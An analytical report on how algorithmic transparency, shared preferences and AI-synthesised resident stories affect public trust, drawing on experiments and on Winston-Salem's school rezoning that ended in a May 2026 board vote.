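In newer randomized experiments, the average effect of transparency on trust is positive and usually small. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy and asked each person to judge six systems in areas such as health, employment and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people slightly more willing to let the system decide. The explanation worked mainly by improving their general attitude to the system. It had less effect on their beliefs about the system, and worries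 about privacy persisted.

The format of an explanation may matter less than having one. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, pictures and ordinary language as ways to explain Bayesian optimisation, a method in which a program chooses which settings to try next. Total trust scores rose with all three formats. None of these newer studies involved people who had just lost something they wanted, so they correct Kizilcec's result only for the general public.

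### Why openness can lower trust

People seem to examine an explanation only when the outcome disappoints them. A parent whose child got the expected school may never read past the first line, while a parent whose child didn't will look for a reason and may become calmer or angrier depending on what they find. Kizilcec explains the peer-grading results this way. The same explanation would account for the earlier studies that found no effect, because most of them ignored whether people had got what they expected. It is also a reason to write mainly for people who got an unfavourable outcome.

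People usually blame overload for the harm done by extra detail. Detail seems to overwhelm people when they have to make sense of it all at once, and much less when they can explore it at their own pace. In Kizilcec's study, learners reported less understanding when they saw the raw grades than when they read only about the procedure. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the participants who got the most information and could experiment with it scored best on the quiz and showed no loss of trust.

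Sometimes trust falls because people have learned something true. If Gothenburg had announced in advance that it measured distances to school in a straight line, parents near the river would rightly have lost confidence in the placements. People can also discover unfairness in a correct calculation. When Lee and colleagues showed groups how an algorithm had divided goods among them, some members came to see the division as fairer and others as less fair.

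Hiding information can do similar damage. To test what people learned from the displays alone, Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three facts about each applicant. One participant objected that these "mystery variables" carried a lot of weight. Every group saw them, so they don't explain why the displays failed to raise trust, but they may have kept trust low in all the groups. A district that publishes all but one of its weights should expect questions about the one it withholds.

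People's existing opinion of an institution can outweigh what it discloses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a study in Thailand in which trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. Atf and Lewis report a project in Vienna in which residents tried a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the details of how it worked, but trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company. A parent who believes that a school district does whatever wealthy people want will probably take its explanation as further evidence of that.

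Openness can also fail to reach people. *Does Transparency Reach Citizens?* compared accountability rules in 28 European countries with survey answers about how transparent government seemed. People in countries with more extensive rules did not tend to see their government as more transparent.

These problems call for different remedies, and a district can find out which one it has. A few factual questions would show whether parents understood the explanation. If they did and can point to a real mistake in the plan, the district should correct it. If they understood the explanation and still distrust the district without naming a fault in the plan, rewriting the letter is unlikely to help.

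### Is trust the right goal?

One view is that public bodies should judge openness by the trust it produces. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point to evidence that people are more willing to comply with authorities they consider fair. Henning and Langenbach add that officials who expect distrust may reject a tool even if it would make better decisions. Confusing data could turn parents against a sound map and leave children in overcrowded schools. On this view, a district should drop disclosures that alarm people for no good reason.

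The other view is that people are owed an account of decisions that affect them, even if it lowers their trust, because trust should depend on quality. Atf and Lewis advise designers to focus on making systems trustworthy, since designers can control that. They also distinguish between giving people selected information to make them trust a system and giving them all the relevant information so that they can decide for themselves. They quote Rudin and colleagues, who say that interpretable models may produce distrust because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

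The empty statement in the German letters is a problem for the first view. It made decisions seem fairer at no cost while giving the applicant no information, so a district that cared only about trust should put it in every letter. Defenders of the first view could reply that such phrases stop working once people see through them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, similarly argues that selective disclosure may stabilise trust on the surface while eroding it over time. That may well be true, but an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show it. Most people would presumably object to the empty statement even if it worked for ever, which suggests that they want something from an explanation besides reassurance.

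In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both counterfactual explanations and ordinary transparency leave people dependent in problematic ways. In Pamuk's view, an explanation should instead help the public scrutinise the power that officials exercise through algorithms and make clear who is responsible. To meet this standard, the earlier letter about North and South would need at least one more sentence naming the people who gave distance and an even mix equal weight.

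The second view also has a problem, because disclosure doesn't always bring trust closer to quality. Kizilcec cites earlier work in which algorithms like the one in the peer-grading experiment made grades about 30% more accurate. Learners who saw the raw grades may therefore have lost trust in a procedure that was better than a simple average. People who want trust to follow quality have reason to present such data carefully, as well as to publish it.

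Researchers could test explanations by this standard if they varied the quality of the decision along with the explanation. Suppose that volunteers judge one of two maps for an imaginary district, a sound one and one based on wrong school capacities. These invented trust ratings, from 1 to 7, show what might happen:

| Explanation | Sound map | Faulty map | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
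| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Warm letter | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Letter with capacities that people can check | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The warm letter produces the highest average trust, and the letter with capacities produces lower average trust than no explanation. But only the letter with capacities helps people tell the two maps apart, and it also raises trust in the sound map. A district confident in its figures would therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to choose that letter.

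## When does showing other people's input help, and when does it backfire?

A family that doesn't get the school it wanted often wants to know what other families asked for and whether they did better. A public body can disclose four kinds of information in reply, and people react to them differently.

| What people see | In a rezoning | In a school match |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences fed into the algorithm | How residents ranked distance, diversity and feeder patterns | How families ranked the schools |
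| Opinions about a proposal | Comments on a draft map | Comments on a plan to give siblings priority |
| Vote totals | How many people preferred Map B | How many people supported the sibling rule |
| Other people's results | Which streets change schools, and how far their children will travel | Which children got which school |

The program uses only the preferences in the top row to draw the map. If a resident learns that most neighbours ranked distance first, that may help explain why the map looks the way it does. Knowing that most neighbours dislike the map may help the resident predict how the board will vote, but it doesn't explain how the program drew it.

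### Dividing snacks with an algorithm

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's preferences and results together. Their laboratory study had 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 apiece using Spliddit, a public website that divides goods according to mathematical definitions of fairness. Participants kept the items they received.

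Participants privately spread 1,000 points across the items to show how much they wanted each one. The algorithm divided the items, and everyone saw who got what. They then rated from 1 to 7 how fair their own result and the group's result were.

Next, participants saw an explanation of the algorithm's rules and a matrix of everyone's points, with each person's items highlighted. This is an invented matrix for three people, with the items they received in bold:

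| | Tess | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | **600** | 250 | 300 |
| Chips | **300** | 150 | 100 |
| Soda | 50 | **450** | 100 |
| Nuts | 50 | 150 | **500** |
| Points received | 900 | 450 | 500 |

The algorithm picks the division with the largest product of everyone's totals. Here the product is 900 × 450 × 500, or 202.5 million. If Omar got the chips instead of Tess, the totals would be much more equal, at 600, 600 and 500, but their product would be only 180 million, so the algorithm gives the chips to Tess.

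After rating the results again, participants could try other divisions on their own screens. The group then discussed the matrix and could agree on a different division, after which everyone gave a third rating. The table separates people who initially rated a result 6 or 7 from those who rated it 5 or lower.

| Result and first rating | Result only | After the rules and matrix | After the chance to change it |
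|---|---|---|---|
| Own result, 6 or 7 (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own result, 5 or lower (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's result, 6 or 7 (28 people) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, 5 or lower (43 people) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

The 71 people's average rating of their own result fell from 5.4 to 5.2 after they saw the matrix, while their average rating of the group's result rose from 4.8 to 5.0. Both averages rose to about 6 after people had a chance to change the division.

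After seeing the matrix, satisfied people became less satisfied and dissatisfied people became more satisfied. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The interviews are better evidence that the matrix had an effect, since participants could point to what in it had changed their minds.

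### Why the same matrix pleased some people and upset others

The matrix often corrected a wrong guess about what others wanted. One participant felt sorry for someone who had received two unappealing items, until the matrix showed how much he wanted them. A woman who had received most of the items wondered if the other person had given them to her because she was a woman, but the other person had wanted only certain items.

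Sixteen people were reassured to find that everyone's totals were roughly equal. Forty-two saw how their own points had led to their result, which made many of them more willing to accept it. One woman was disappointed to get the item she liked least, but then saw that she had given it 50 points and the other person had given it none.

Where the totals were uneven, the matrix showed that too, and 30 people objected. Some of them had done well, including 15 who had received their first choice and assumed that everyone else had as well. The participant with the highest total in one group complained that the algorithm "favored my choices over the others'".

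The matrix also showed that some people had spread their points widely, while others had put nearly all of them on one or two items. One participant thought that these strategies shouldn't have made such a difference to the result.

Eight people disagreed with the algorithm's idea of fairness. One wanted to minimize the gaps between people's totals, so in the invented example he would presumably have given Omar the chips. He had read the rule without objecting and disagreed only when he saw what it did. A school district could face similar late objections if it asks residents to approve its goals before anyone has seen a map. For example, a parent may think it reasonable to give distance and diversity equal weight until doing so adds 20 minutes to their child's journey.

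Disclosure can also shift blame from the algorithm to the people whose input it used. Twelve participants concluded that any unfairness came from how people had assigned their points, not from the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". This made the results more acceptable, but the same conclusion would suit a public body whose algorithm worked badly. In a school match, for example, the district decides how many places each school has and who gets priority. If a letter shows only the family's ranking, parents may blame themselves for a shortage of places.

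### Why it helped to let groups change the result

Only five of the 23 groups changed the algorithm's division, but all 23 considered the result fair once they'd had the chance to change it. Seventeen people said that trying to improve the division had shown them there was no better one. For example, someone who moves the chips from Tess to Omar immediately sees what Tess loses.

People also learned things from the discussion that points can't express. When one participant explained that she wanted an item for a flight, another immediately felt that she should have it. In the same group, a woman who didn't get the item she most wanted was pleased when someone offered her two others, even though she didn't want them.

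The totals sometimes made this harder. In one group, a person with only one item wanted to give it to somebody who valued it more. Both were happy with the idea until a third person pointed out that it would greatly reduce the giver's total. The receiver then felt uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged. Eleven people found it hard to go against the totals, and seven found it hard to say they were unhappy when their totals suggested they shouldn't be.

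The study can't separate the effect of control from the effect of discussion because every group got both. It also had no comparison group that only rated the results three times, and everyone saw the matrix before they could change anything. Lee and colleagues conclude that transparency without control may backfire, but they would need a group with control and no matrix to find out how much the matrix and control each contributed.

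Ten thousand families can't settle a school map by talking to each other and giving something up, as five people sharing snacks can, and what one neighbourhood gives up may affect its children for years. A district could still let residents move a block on a draft map and see the effect on school capacity, travel and families in other blocks. The tool would need to include all the realistic options. Lee and colleagues warn that interactive displays can create the illusion that an algorithm is fair. In the earlier example with three schools, a tool that offered only North and South would lead people to think no compromise existed, even though East was one.

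### Knowing what other people got

If people know only their own result, they have little to compare it with. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*, proposed that people then judge their result by the fairness of the procedure instead.

In a follow-up, van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998) examined which comparisons weaken this effect. When participants got more or less than they had expected, the fairness of the procedure strongly affected how they judged their result. It mattered less when they knew what another person had got, whether or not the two results were the same. *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions When Judging the Fairness of Inequality* similarly cites several studies in which procedures made little difference to people's judgements once unequal results were prominent.

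These findings are a problem for a district that hopes a fair hearing will make up for an unwelcome school boundary map, because everyone can see on the map what happened to the next street. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma*, a review about another burden that depends on where people live, reports that people given a voice in an allocation see the result as fairer, whatever the final distribution. But residents under a flight path also usually know which neighbourhoods are quieter. A hearing may therefore do less to make the result seem fair to them, or to the district's families, than it did for participants who knew only their own result.

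School matches are different because other children's results are mostly private. If a district published them, parents would probably pay more attention to who did better and less to how the match worked. They might see that a child with a worse lottery number got into the school they wanted for their own child, and not know that the other child had a sibling there. Cut-offs for each priority group let parents compare results and see why they differ, without identifying anyone as long as the groups are large.

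The order of disclosure may also matter. In two experiments, *Procedural and Distributive Justice* found that the information people received first influenced their judgements of fairness more than what they received later. A district that wants families to judge its rules on their merits should probably publish them before the results, because families who first learn about sibling priority from a rejection letter are likely to see it as an excuse.

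### Why parents want to see other people's opinions

Seven of the 16 parents in the first BoundarEase study wanted to know what others were saying about the proposed boundaries, but for different reasons. Two less active parents hoped to learn more about what was going on or find a good idea they could support. Another wanted to build a coalition and to see "how hard they will have to work" to change the decision if the majority disagreed.

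Overney and colleagues decided not to give the most active parents access to all the feedback, because those parents might use it to promote their own agendas. They also worried that a convenient tool would give organised families more time to lobby the board, or let a powerful minority flood a discussion with posts.

The concern is reasonable, but withholding a summary may not address it. People like the parent who read 2,200 pages of comments will learn what others think anyway, but a parent with a full-time job and ten free minutes will not. Building a coalition is also an ordinary part of politics, and families in a small neighbourhood may have no other way to influence an elected board.

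A readable summary can also make feedback less hostile, depending on its design. Overney and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Faridani and colleagues grouped online comments into interactive clusters to help users explore different views. These users reported more agreement and respect than those who saw the same kind of comments listed by date.

### When a percentage misleads

Vote totals are quick to read, and one BoundarEase parent wanted to know how many people had given a map five stars. Others distrusted such counts. One feared people would manipulate the survey and that percentages alone would be misleading. Two wanted more context, such as whether the people voting for a proposal lived in the affected area. A parent in the second study said some communities had been "submitting over and over to skew the data".

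Counts can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose that 1,000 people respond to a draft map, each of them once, and 700 oppose it. Half of the responses come from one neighbourhood that has only 10% of the area's families, and 90% of those responses oppose the map. The other 500 responses are evenly split. If the district corrected for this by number of families, much as the Winston-Salem team corrected its survey by race, the share opposed would be

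0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

The district could truthfully report that 70% of responses opposed the map, but its best estimate of opposition among families would be 54%. Even that estimate assumes that respondents were typical of their neighbourhoods, which they probably were not, because people with strong feelings are more likely to respond.

The neighbourhood's objections are just as serious after the correction. If its children would have the longest new journeys, the board needs to know that 90% of the responses from there were against the plan. A district should report the responses from affected streets separately from everyone else's. It should also say how many households responded, because one family may send several submissions.

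Showing people a running total before they respond creates another problem, because some may follow the majority. A district can avoid this by recording people's first answers, then showing them what others think and letting them revise. BoundarEase did roughly this, but with a written perspective instead of a count.

### A perspective from a student who didn't exist

After parents rated a map and wrote their comments, BoundarEase showed them an excerpt from a testimonial, which they could expand. The testimonial described how a student with different priorities might suffer if the district gave less weight to certain goals. Parents could then change their rating and comments before submitting them.

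GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, generated the testimonial in the voice of an imaginary student. Overney and colleagues planned to use real accounts from students and parents in later versions.

Eight of the 12 parents appreciated reading perspectives different from their own. One said she might be missing a question or a thought. Another recalled that the real rezoning got "really ugly" and thought other people's stories would have helped early on, before it became so emotional. A third suggested the feature might make people more willing to compromise on maps they had rated poorly.

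Other reactions were less favourable. One parent doubted that anyone would stop to reconsider, because the subject was so heated and most people wanted what was best for their own family. Another worried about the influence on impressionable people, and said that a quote in favour of each of the four goals would "feel a lot less leading". Two parents recommended showing more than one perspective and including more positive stories.

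The complaint that the feature led readers seems justified. It deliberately showed each parent a conflicting viewpoint, and described only the harm that the parent's own priorities might do. A parent who ranked distance first might read about a student stuck in a segregated school, but not about one who avoided an hour on the bus. Showing an account from each side would have tested more fairly whether people can take in another view.

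The student in the testimonial was invented, which makes this worse. The harm described may be realistic, but nobody in the district had reported it. Parents who already distrusted the district's data would have had good reason to reject the whole exercise if they had later learned that the student was fictional.

Most parents liked the feature, but it may not have changed how they thought. Overney and colleagues concluded that the site did little to help people see how their preferences could lead to bad results for others. Some participants skipped the testimonial.

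### Turning 2,480 comments into 124 stories

The Winston-Salem rezoning provided far more real accounts than anyone could easily read. Besides the survey, the district had about 170 hours of meeting recordings. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe turning some of this material into short first-person stories, a process they call StoryBuilder. Residents could read the stories on a website called StorySharer.

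The survey and meetings produced 15,104 separate quotes. The team took the 2,480 that described a personal experience and left out those that only gave an opinion or a suggestion. StoryBuilder then worked in five steps:

1. A language model split each comment into events and the meaning that the speaker drew from them.
2. Two models listed 1,048 themes, which a researcher reduced to 190 with help from one of the models.
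3. A model sorted the comments into themes three times, and StoryBuilder kept a match only if all three attempts agreed.
4. For each theme, a model combined three to five comments into a story with a single narrator and citations to the original comments.
5. The researchers reviewed the 190 stories. They dropped 66, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged.

The computing cost only about $250, but the people who reviewed the stories needed to know the community well. They tried to balance supportive and critical views on each topic.

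Combining comments into one story can give the narrator more problems than any real family has, and reviewers can't easily fix this. As one resident said in an interview, "We've just created an avatar parent." Suppose one parent describes a long bus ride, another has a daughter who lost her friends, and a third complains that the school has no music teacher. The narrator has all three problems, although each family may have only one.

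The citations were supposed to let readers check the stories against what people had said. But when six of the authors assessed 20 of the generated stories, they judged the citations correct only 55% of the time, and they disagreed more about this than about anything else they assessed. They found the stories readable in 99% of their ratings and believable in 97%, so a reader couldn't tell from how well a story read or how believable it seemed whether its sources supported it.

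Newer models might make fewer mistakes than the ones used here. The team read every story before publishing it but checked the citations only in selected stories, such as those with a surprising claim. The website warned readers about possible errors and let them report any they found.

The stories were not a representative sample of the comments either. They cited 401 of the 2,480 comments, or about 16%, in a total of 563 citations. Survey answers made up 56% of the comments but only 38% of the citations, so people who had spoken at meetings were overrepresented. The reviewers added 177 short themes for prominent concerns that had no story, which reduced the risk of leaving a concern out altogether.

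### What Winston-Salem residents did with the stories

StorySharer opened in February 2025 on the same website as the district's draft maps. Over four months it had 2,183 sessions, of which 1,675 lasted at least three seconds. Refreshing the page started a new session, so these counts may include the same person more than once.

Readers went beyond the landing page in only 550 sessions and opened a citation in 194, or 12% of active sessions. If all 194 were among the 550, that is about a third of them, quite a high share for something like a footnote. Even so, most readers relied on stories whose sources they never checked. One resident said the citations eased her worry that the team had cherry-picked comments, but she predicted that nobody would click on them.

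The average session lasted 6.2 minutes, but this is a poor guide to a typical visit because the standard deviation was about an hour, and a few people who left the page open could have raised the average a lot. Only 16 sessions used the Spanish translation, although nearly a third of the district's students are Hispanic. A form for residents to add anything the stories had missed received one response.

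Readers could also rate each story. The median rating for trust was 1.5 out of 5 for stories about diversity, compared with 5 for other topics. Parents' stories had a median of 5, students' stories 3 and staff stories 1. These ratings came from only 56 sessions, so a few determined critics could have produced the low ones. Most visitors were probably parents, who may have found it easier to believe other parents.

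Ratings for trust and for how relatable a story felt were closely correlated (r = 0.85), though this may be because some people clicked the same number for every question. If the link is real, it limits what stories can do, because readers will have the least trust in accounts of lives unlike their own, which are the accounts a district would most want them to consider.

The team also interviewed 21 community members, who each read one story from a parent pleased about rezoning and one about its negative effects on students. Seventeen found the stories and citations authentic, although eight had concerns, mostly about the stories. Twelve responded to the first story by talking about their own family or experience. Everyone recognised something in the events, but people who already opposed the rezoning often accepted the events and rejected the conclusion.

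Some residents wanted fewer stories and more numbers. One found 124 stories too many and would have preferred to read that "75% of the people said that transportation was an issue". A story can help readers understand why a long bus ride matters to a family, but it doesn't show how many families have the same problem.

The researchers had a stake in the project's success. Two of the nine authors held leadership roles in the district during the rezoning, and the district had hired five others as consultants to help with public engagement and draw up possible boundaries. They disclose these ties and say they shortened the review of the stories to meet the district's deadlines. The usage figures depend little on the researchers' judgement, but in the interviews residents may have been polite to people connected with the project.

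### Experiences or opinions?

To test the form of the stories separately, Overney and colleagues ran an experiment with parents of public-school students across the United States and analysed the answers of 198 of them. Each parent read four accounts based on the Winston-Salem comments, two in favour of changing boundaries to increase diversity and two against.

The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of four versions. One version focused on what had happened to people, another on their opinions, and a third mixed the two. The fourth consisted of lightly edited excerpts from the original comments.

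| Average rating, 1–5 | Mostly experiences | Mostly opinions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the perspective | 3.72 | 3.29 | 3.77 |

Readers also trusted the people behind the accounts more when they shared experiences (3.64) than when they shared opinions (3.26). The differences are modest, but they appeared after a few minutes of reading, and for readers who had a side, half of the accounts in each version argued against it.

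Which version of the accounts parents read did not affect their positions on rezoning in their own districts. No version made them more likely to think about the whole community rather than their own family. With about 50 parents per version, the experiment could have missed a small shift. Still, a district shouldn't publish stories in the hope of winning support for a map. Stories can more realistically help people who disagree think better of each other, which may be worthwhile when a dispute has divided neighbours.

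The experiment supports choosing experiences over opinions more strongly than it supports writing stories with AI. Overney and colleagues emphasise differences in respect and trust between the rewritten versions. Those differences don't show that any rewritten version did better than the excerpts, which need much less processing and can't attribute one parent's problems to another.

Parents also gave their ratings before they learned that a language model had written the stories. Many had already suspected it, including 48% of those who read the mixed version, the kind used in Winston-Salem. Among those who read the real excerpts, 28% also suspected AI. Once they knew, many weren't bothered, but some who had read about experiences felt upset or even scammed. A district that labels such stories as AI-written from the start may gain less trust than the experiment suggests.

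The Winston-Salem interviewees were more relaxed about the use of AI, and only five had criticisms. They knew how many comments the district had received, and they heard that people had reviewed the stories. They had also volunteered to give further feedback, so they may have been more sympathetic than other residents.

### Publishing comments that people can check and use

A district could combine counts with short quotes from real comments. An invented entry on a page about a draft map might read:

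> **Longer drives under Map B**
>
> 310 households commented on driving time. Of the 190 on streets that would change schools, 160 object to the map. Of the 120 on other streets, 85 support it.
>
> "I start work at seven and can't drive her across town." (parent, affected street)
>
> "Our school has classes in the corridor." (parent, another street)
>
> We chose one comment from each side. You can read the others below and comment on this map until March 14.

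The counts show that the objections come mainly from the families who would have to drive further. The quotes show what is at stake on each side, and the note makes clear that one quote from each side doesn't mean the sides are equally large. Without the counts, the quotes could make a view held by five people look as common as one held by five hundred.

Links to the original comments let suspicious readers check the selection, but they also create a privacy risk. The excerpts cited in StorySharer averaged 237 words. A parent who writes that much about a child's disability, a bullying incident and a change of school may be easy to recognise, even after the district removes names. Before people comment, a district should tell them what it might publish. It can then shorten the excerpts and combine very small groups, since a label like "one teacher at Oak Hill" identifies someone almost as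 well as a name does.

Privacy matters even more with preferences and results. Lee and colleagues could show everyone's points because participants didn't mind revealing how much they liked chocolate. A list of how each family ranked the local schools would be much more sensitive, and could embarrass a parent who had ranked the neighbourhood school last. Other families could learn most of what they need to know about demand from the totals for each school.

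The example includes a closing date so that people can respond to each other's input while there is still time, which is also why Lee and colleagues let groups revise their results. A parent who reads the comments in February can answer an argument, suggest another street or find others who want the same change.

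## What happened when algorithm-made school plans were put to the public?

The Winston-Salem school board voted on new boundaries in May 2026, after the district had spent about two years asking residents for their views. The approved map moves fewer children than the algorithm's drafts probably would have, and officials had come to present it mainly as a way to save money. Boston in 2017 and England in 2020 gave people far less time to respond to algorithm-made plans, and officials in both places abandoned the plans within weeks.

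### Why Winston-Salem wanted a new map

In March 2024, the district's chief equity officer, Effie McMillian, told the board that nearly 70% of its schools were socioeconomically segregated. WFDD (2024) reported that families zoned for one middle school had a median income of more than $100,000, nearly five times that of families zoned for another. McMillian gave this as one reason for seeking the federal grant, and the other was that nobody had looked at the boundaries as a whole for about 30 years.

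The district bused students to desegregate its schools until the 1990s, when court orders ended and school choice began. Guan and colleagues recount that news of the grant brought hope, but also fear about what would happen to people's own children and home values. The board had five Democrats and four Republicans.

Officials gave both social and practical reasons for redrawing the school zones. Before releasing any maps, Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools summarised research linking socioeconomically mixed schools to better academic results and fewer suspensions. Frank Pantano, who led the project with McMillian, stressed that the state required efficient bus routes and that the district had to do the work "one way or another". In WS Chronicle's *WS/FCS requesting feedback on proposed residential zones* (2025), the superintendent, Tricia McManus, said that the county had gained 100,000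 residents since the last redrawing and that some families drove past a nearer school to reach their assigned one.

Pantano admitted in the same article that the district had "dropped the ball" by leaving the boundaries unchanged for so long. He said that families elsewhere expect changes every few years, and that the district was taking its time so people would be less shocked.

### Three maps to comment on

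WS/FCS published Maps A, B and C on February 25, 2025. It invited people to look up how each map would affect them, fill in a survey or come to one of 11 listening sessions. It said that the board would not vote until August and that no student would have to leave their current school. The BoundarEase parents had asked for much of this, including a simple way to see their own family's result and enough time to think about it.

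The published trade-offs described the whole district, but many of the objections were local. The entire village of Clemmons had been in West Forsyth High School's zone, but all three drafts moved part of it to Parkland High, according to the Clemmons Courier's *School system presents redistricting plans, sets dates for community feedback sessions* (2025). Maps A and C moved an area around Idols Road, and Map B also moved the Clemmons West area, reaching as far as Interstate 40.

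Old Gold & Black, a student newspaper, reported that parents worried that journeys would be longer, friends would be separated and the district might not achieve its diversity aims. McManus reassured them that every school had strengths "beyond just a school grade". The algorithm took no account of those grades, so the district couldn't use its scores for the maps to answer parents who thought their child was being sent to a worse school.

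### What the first comments changed

After more than 2,700 comments, Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools revised the draft maps and listed some of the changes. Staff returned parts of Clemmons to their old schools and moved some neighbourhoods back to Whitaker Elementary to shorten drives. They adjusted the zones of two elementary schools that were moving to new buildings elsewhere, and reunited a Kernersville neighbourhood that the drafts had split. They also returned part of the Reynolds High zone to Parkland to leave room at Reynolds for students who chose to go there.

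Residents could see from this list that comments had changed the map, and in most cases why. But the list included only changes that staff had made, so people whose requests were missing couldn't tell whether staff had rejected them, postponed them or never read them. It also didn't give the drawbacks of each change. For example, returning part of Clemmons to West Forsyth might have made the two high schools less balanced, and a resident who cared about balance would have needed the figures from before and after the change.

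McMillian told residents that the district wanted them to help design the best map for everyone, not pick one of the maps. That is a sensible way to use comments, but it fit poorly with the feedback form, which some residents said asked them which map they preferred.

### The opponents' case

Residents of Lochurst, a neighbourhood in Pfafftown, objected in a petition to the board, *Constitutional Rights Implication and Impacts of Proposed Rezoning for Lochurst*. They wanted to keep their current schools, including Vienna Elementary, a five-minute drive away. All three maps would have sent nearly all of the neighbourhood to schools the residents described as among the lowest-performing in the district.

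The residents' most specific complaint was that, for the first two days after the maps made the local news, anyone who opposed all three had to choose "no preference" on the form. Suppose 200 people responded in that time and 120 of them rejected every map. The results would have shown 120 people with no preference, which a board member might easily read as indifference. The residents acknowledged there was a comment box, but written objections aren't included in a count unless someone reads and adds them.

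They also objected that the district gave them a summary of "curated responses". They had looked at the raw comments and said that there were at least as many opponents as supporters, and that the summaries understated the opposition. They may have meant StorySharer, which Overney and colleagues say the district presented as an official report on the first feedback. Anyone who read its AI-written stories as a tally of opinion would have felt misled.

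The district had acknowledged the disagreement before the maps came out, in an announcement that described critics' worries about bus rides and academic results as well as supporters' hopes. But McMillian also said that "a large number of people" valued socioeconomic diversity, without giving a figure that opponents could check. A count of comments for and against each map, with the early responses reported separately, would have dealt with both complaints better than another summary. Residents could compare the summaries with the raw comments, which is also a good argument for publishing those comments.

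The third complaint was that planners had told residents to review maps "produced by an algorithm" without effectively disclosing the metrics and data behind them. This seems only partly fair, because the district had named its goals and scored the maps on diversity, feeder patterns and distance. But the research paper giving the formula, the survey weights and the definition of low socioeconomic status came out in September 2025, about seven months after the maps.

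Even that paper could not have shown Lochurst residents why the program had moved their neighbourhood. They asked why the plan affected them so badly when another neighbourhood, Greenbrier Farms, was closer to the new schools. Planners could have compared the two neighbourhoods, showing the driving distances, the socioeconomic mix and the effect on school capacity if either one moved. Without such a comparison, the residents concluded that the plan had "prioritized" their neighbourhood "for capture".

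The published model has no term for a named neighbourhood, so nothing in it suggests that someone singled Lochurst out. But a program that rewards a more even mix will tend to move better-off areas into schools with many poorer students, if the distance allows. Simply denying that Lochurst was targeted would therefore have been unconvincing. It would have been more honest to explain that the program selected areas by their characteristics, not by name, and to give Lochurst's figures.

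Better information might have removed some of the suspicion, but probably not the opposition. The residents argued that a move would lower the value of their homes, amount to an unconstitutional taking of property and drive families into private schools. They preferred magnet schools, which attract a mix of students by choice. Explaining the formula could not have answered these arguments, because they concern the result and the district's way of pursuing diversity.

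### A smaller map

In June 2025 the district replaced the drafts with one consolidated map. Pantano said in the Clemmons Courier's *WS/FCS hosting second round of feedback sessions for redistricting* (2025) that the district had "heard the community" and was limiting the changes to those needed to improve efficiency and cut costs. Residents could again enter an address and comment online. The new map would rezone only about 12% of students, as Diaz reported in *WS/FCS to seek feedback on revised residential boundary changes next week* (2025).

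The board did not vote in August as planned. The district was dealing with a financial crisis, and in September the US Department of Education ended the grant programme that had paid for the project. The department's *Notice of Non-Continuation of Grant Award* (2025) ended one recipient's funding on September 30, and Education Week (2025) reported that the money would go to mental health support in schools. It isn't clear how much this affected Winston-Salem, whose two-year grant was nearly over. The district had scaled back the map three months before the cancellation, so the cancellation can't have prompted that decision, although the changing political climate might have.

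By the time a board committee reviewed the plan in late 2025, the district had heard from more than 18,200 people, according to Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Board of Education Wrap-Up*. On May 12, 2026, the full board approved new boundaries six to three. The board had only five Democrats, so at least one Republican must have voted in favour.

Some members doubted that the district could manage such a change while recovering from its financial crisis. Pantano replied that the old boundaries required extra routes and drivers, so the change would save work, WFDD reported. The crisis had made the efficiency argument stronger than it was when the project began.

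### How far did the final map move from the algorithm's drafts?

The best available comparison uses the two sets of runs that Guan and colleagues describe as closest to Maps A and C. The table combines the results of these runs for elementary, middle and high schools, weighting the fall in dissimilarity by the number of students at each level. The figures for the approved map come from the district.

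| Map | Rezoned | Improvement in socioeconomic mix | Change in feeder splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance-only runs, closest to Map A | 24% of students | Dissimilarity down about 16% | Up 64% |
| School-weighted runs, closest to Map C | 17% of students | Dissimilarity down about 5% | None |
| Approved map | 11.7% of student addresses | "5.1%", measure not defined | Down 31% |

The approved map therefore moves about half as many students as the runs closest to Map A, and about 30% fewer than those closest to Map C. These comparisons are rough because the published drafts differed somewhat from the runs, and the share of addresses moved may not equal the share of students moved. It is unclear how much of the final map came from new runs of the program and how much from staff editing. Still, public comment, or the officials' response to it, led to a plan that moves considerably fewer students.

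The approved map's effect on the socioeconomic goal is harder to establish. If the district's 5.1% figure is a fall in dissimilarity, the map reduces it about as much as the runs closest to Map C, while moving fewer students, and about a third as much as the runs closest to Map A. That would be a respectable result for a compromise. But the figure could measure something else, such as the average gap between each school and the district as a whole, which would make the comparison invalid.

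In the published runs, the solver proved that no map could cut the number of feeder links between schools by more than 28% under the rules then in force. The district's 31% must therefore come from different rules, different data or another way of counting. Any of these could be reasonable, but a resident who compared the two documents might well suspect a mistake.

The distance figures had a similar problem. In June 2025, McMillian said that the map would shorten drives by about a mile on average. Even the runs designed only to shorten drives had saved 0.15 miles per elementary student and about 0.3 miles per middle or high school student, so the one-mile figure was almost certainly not an average over all students. The later figure was 1.19 miles per bus route. That matters for the budget, but parents can't tell from it whether their child will get home earlier.

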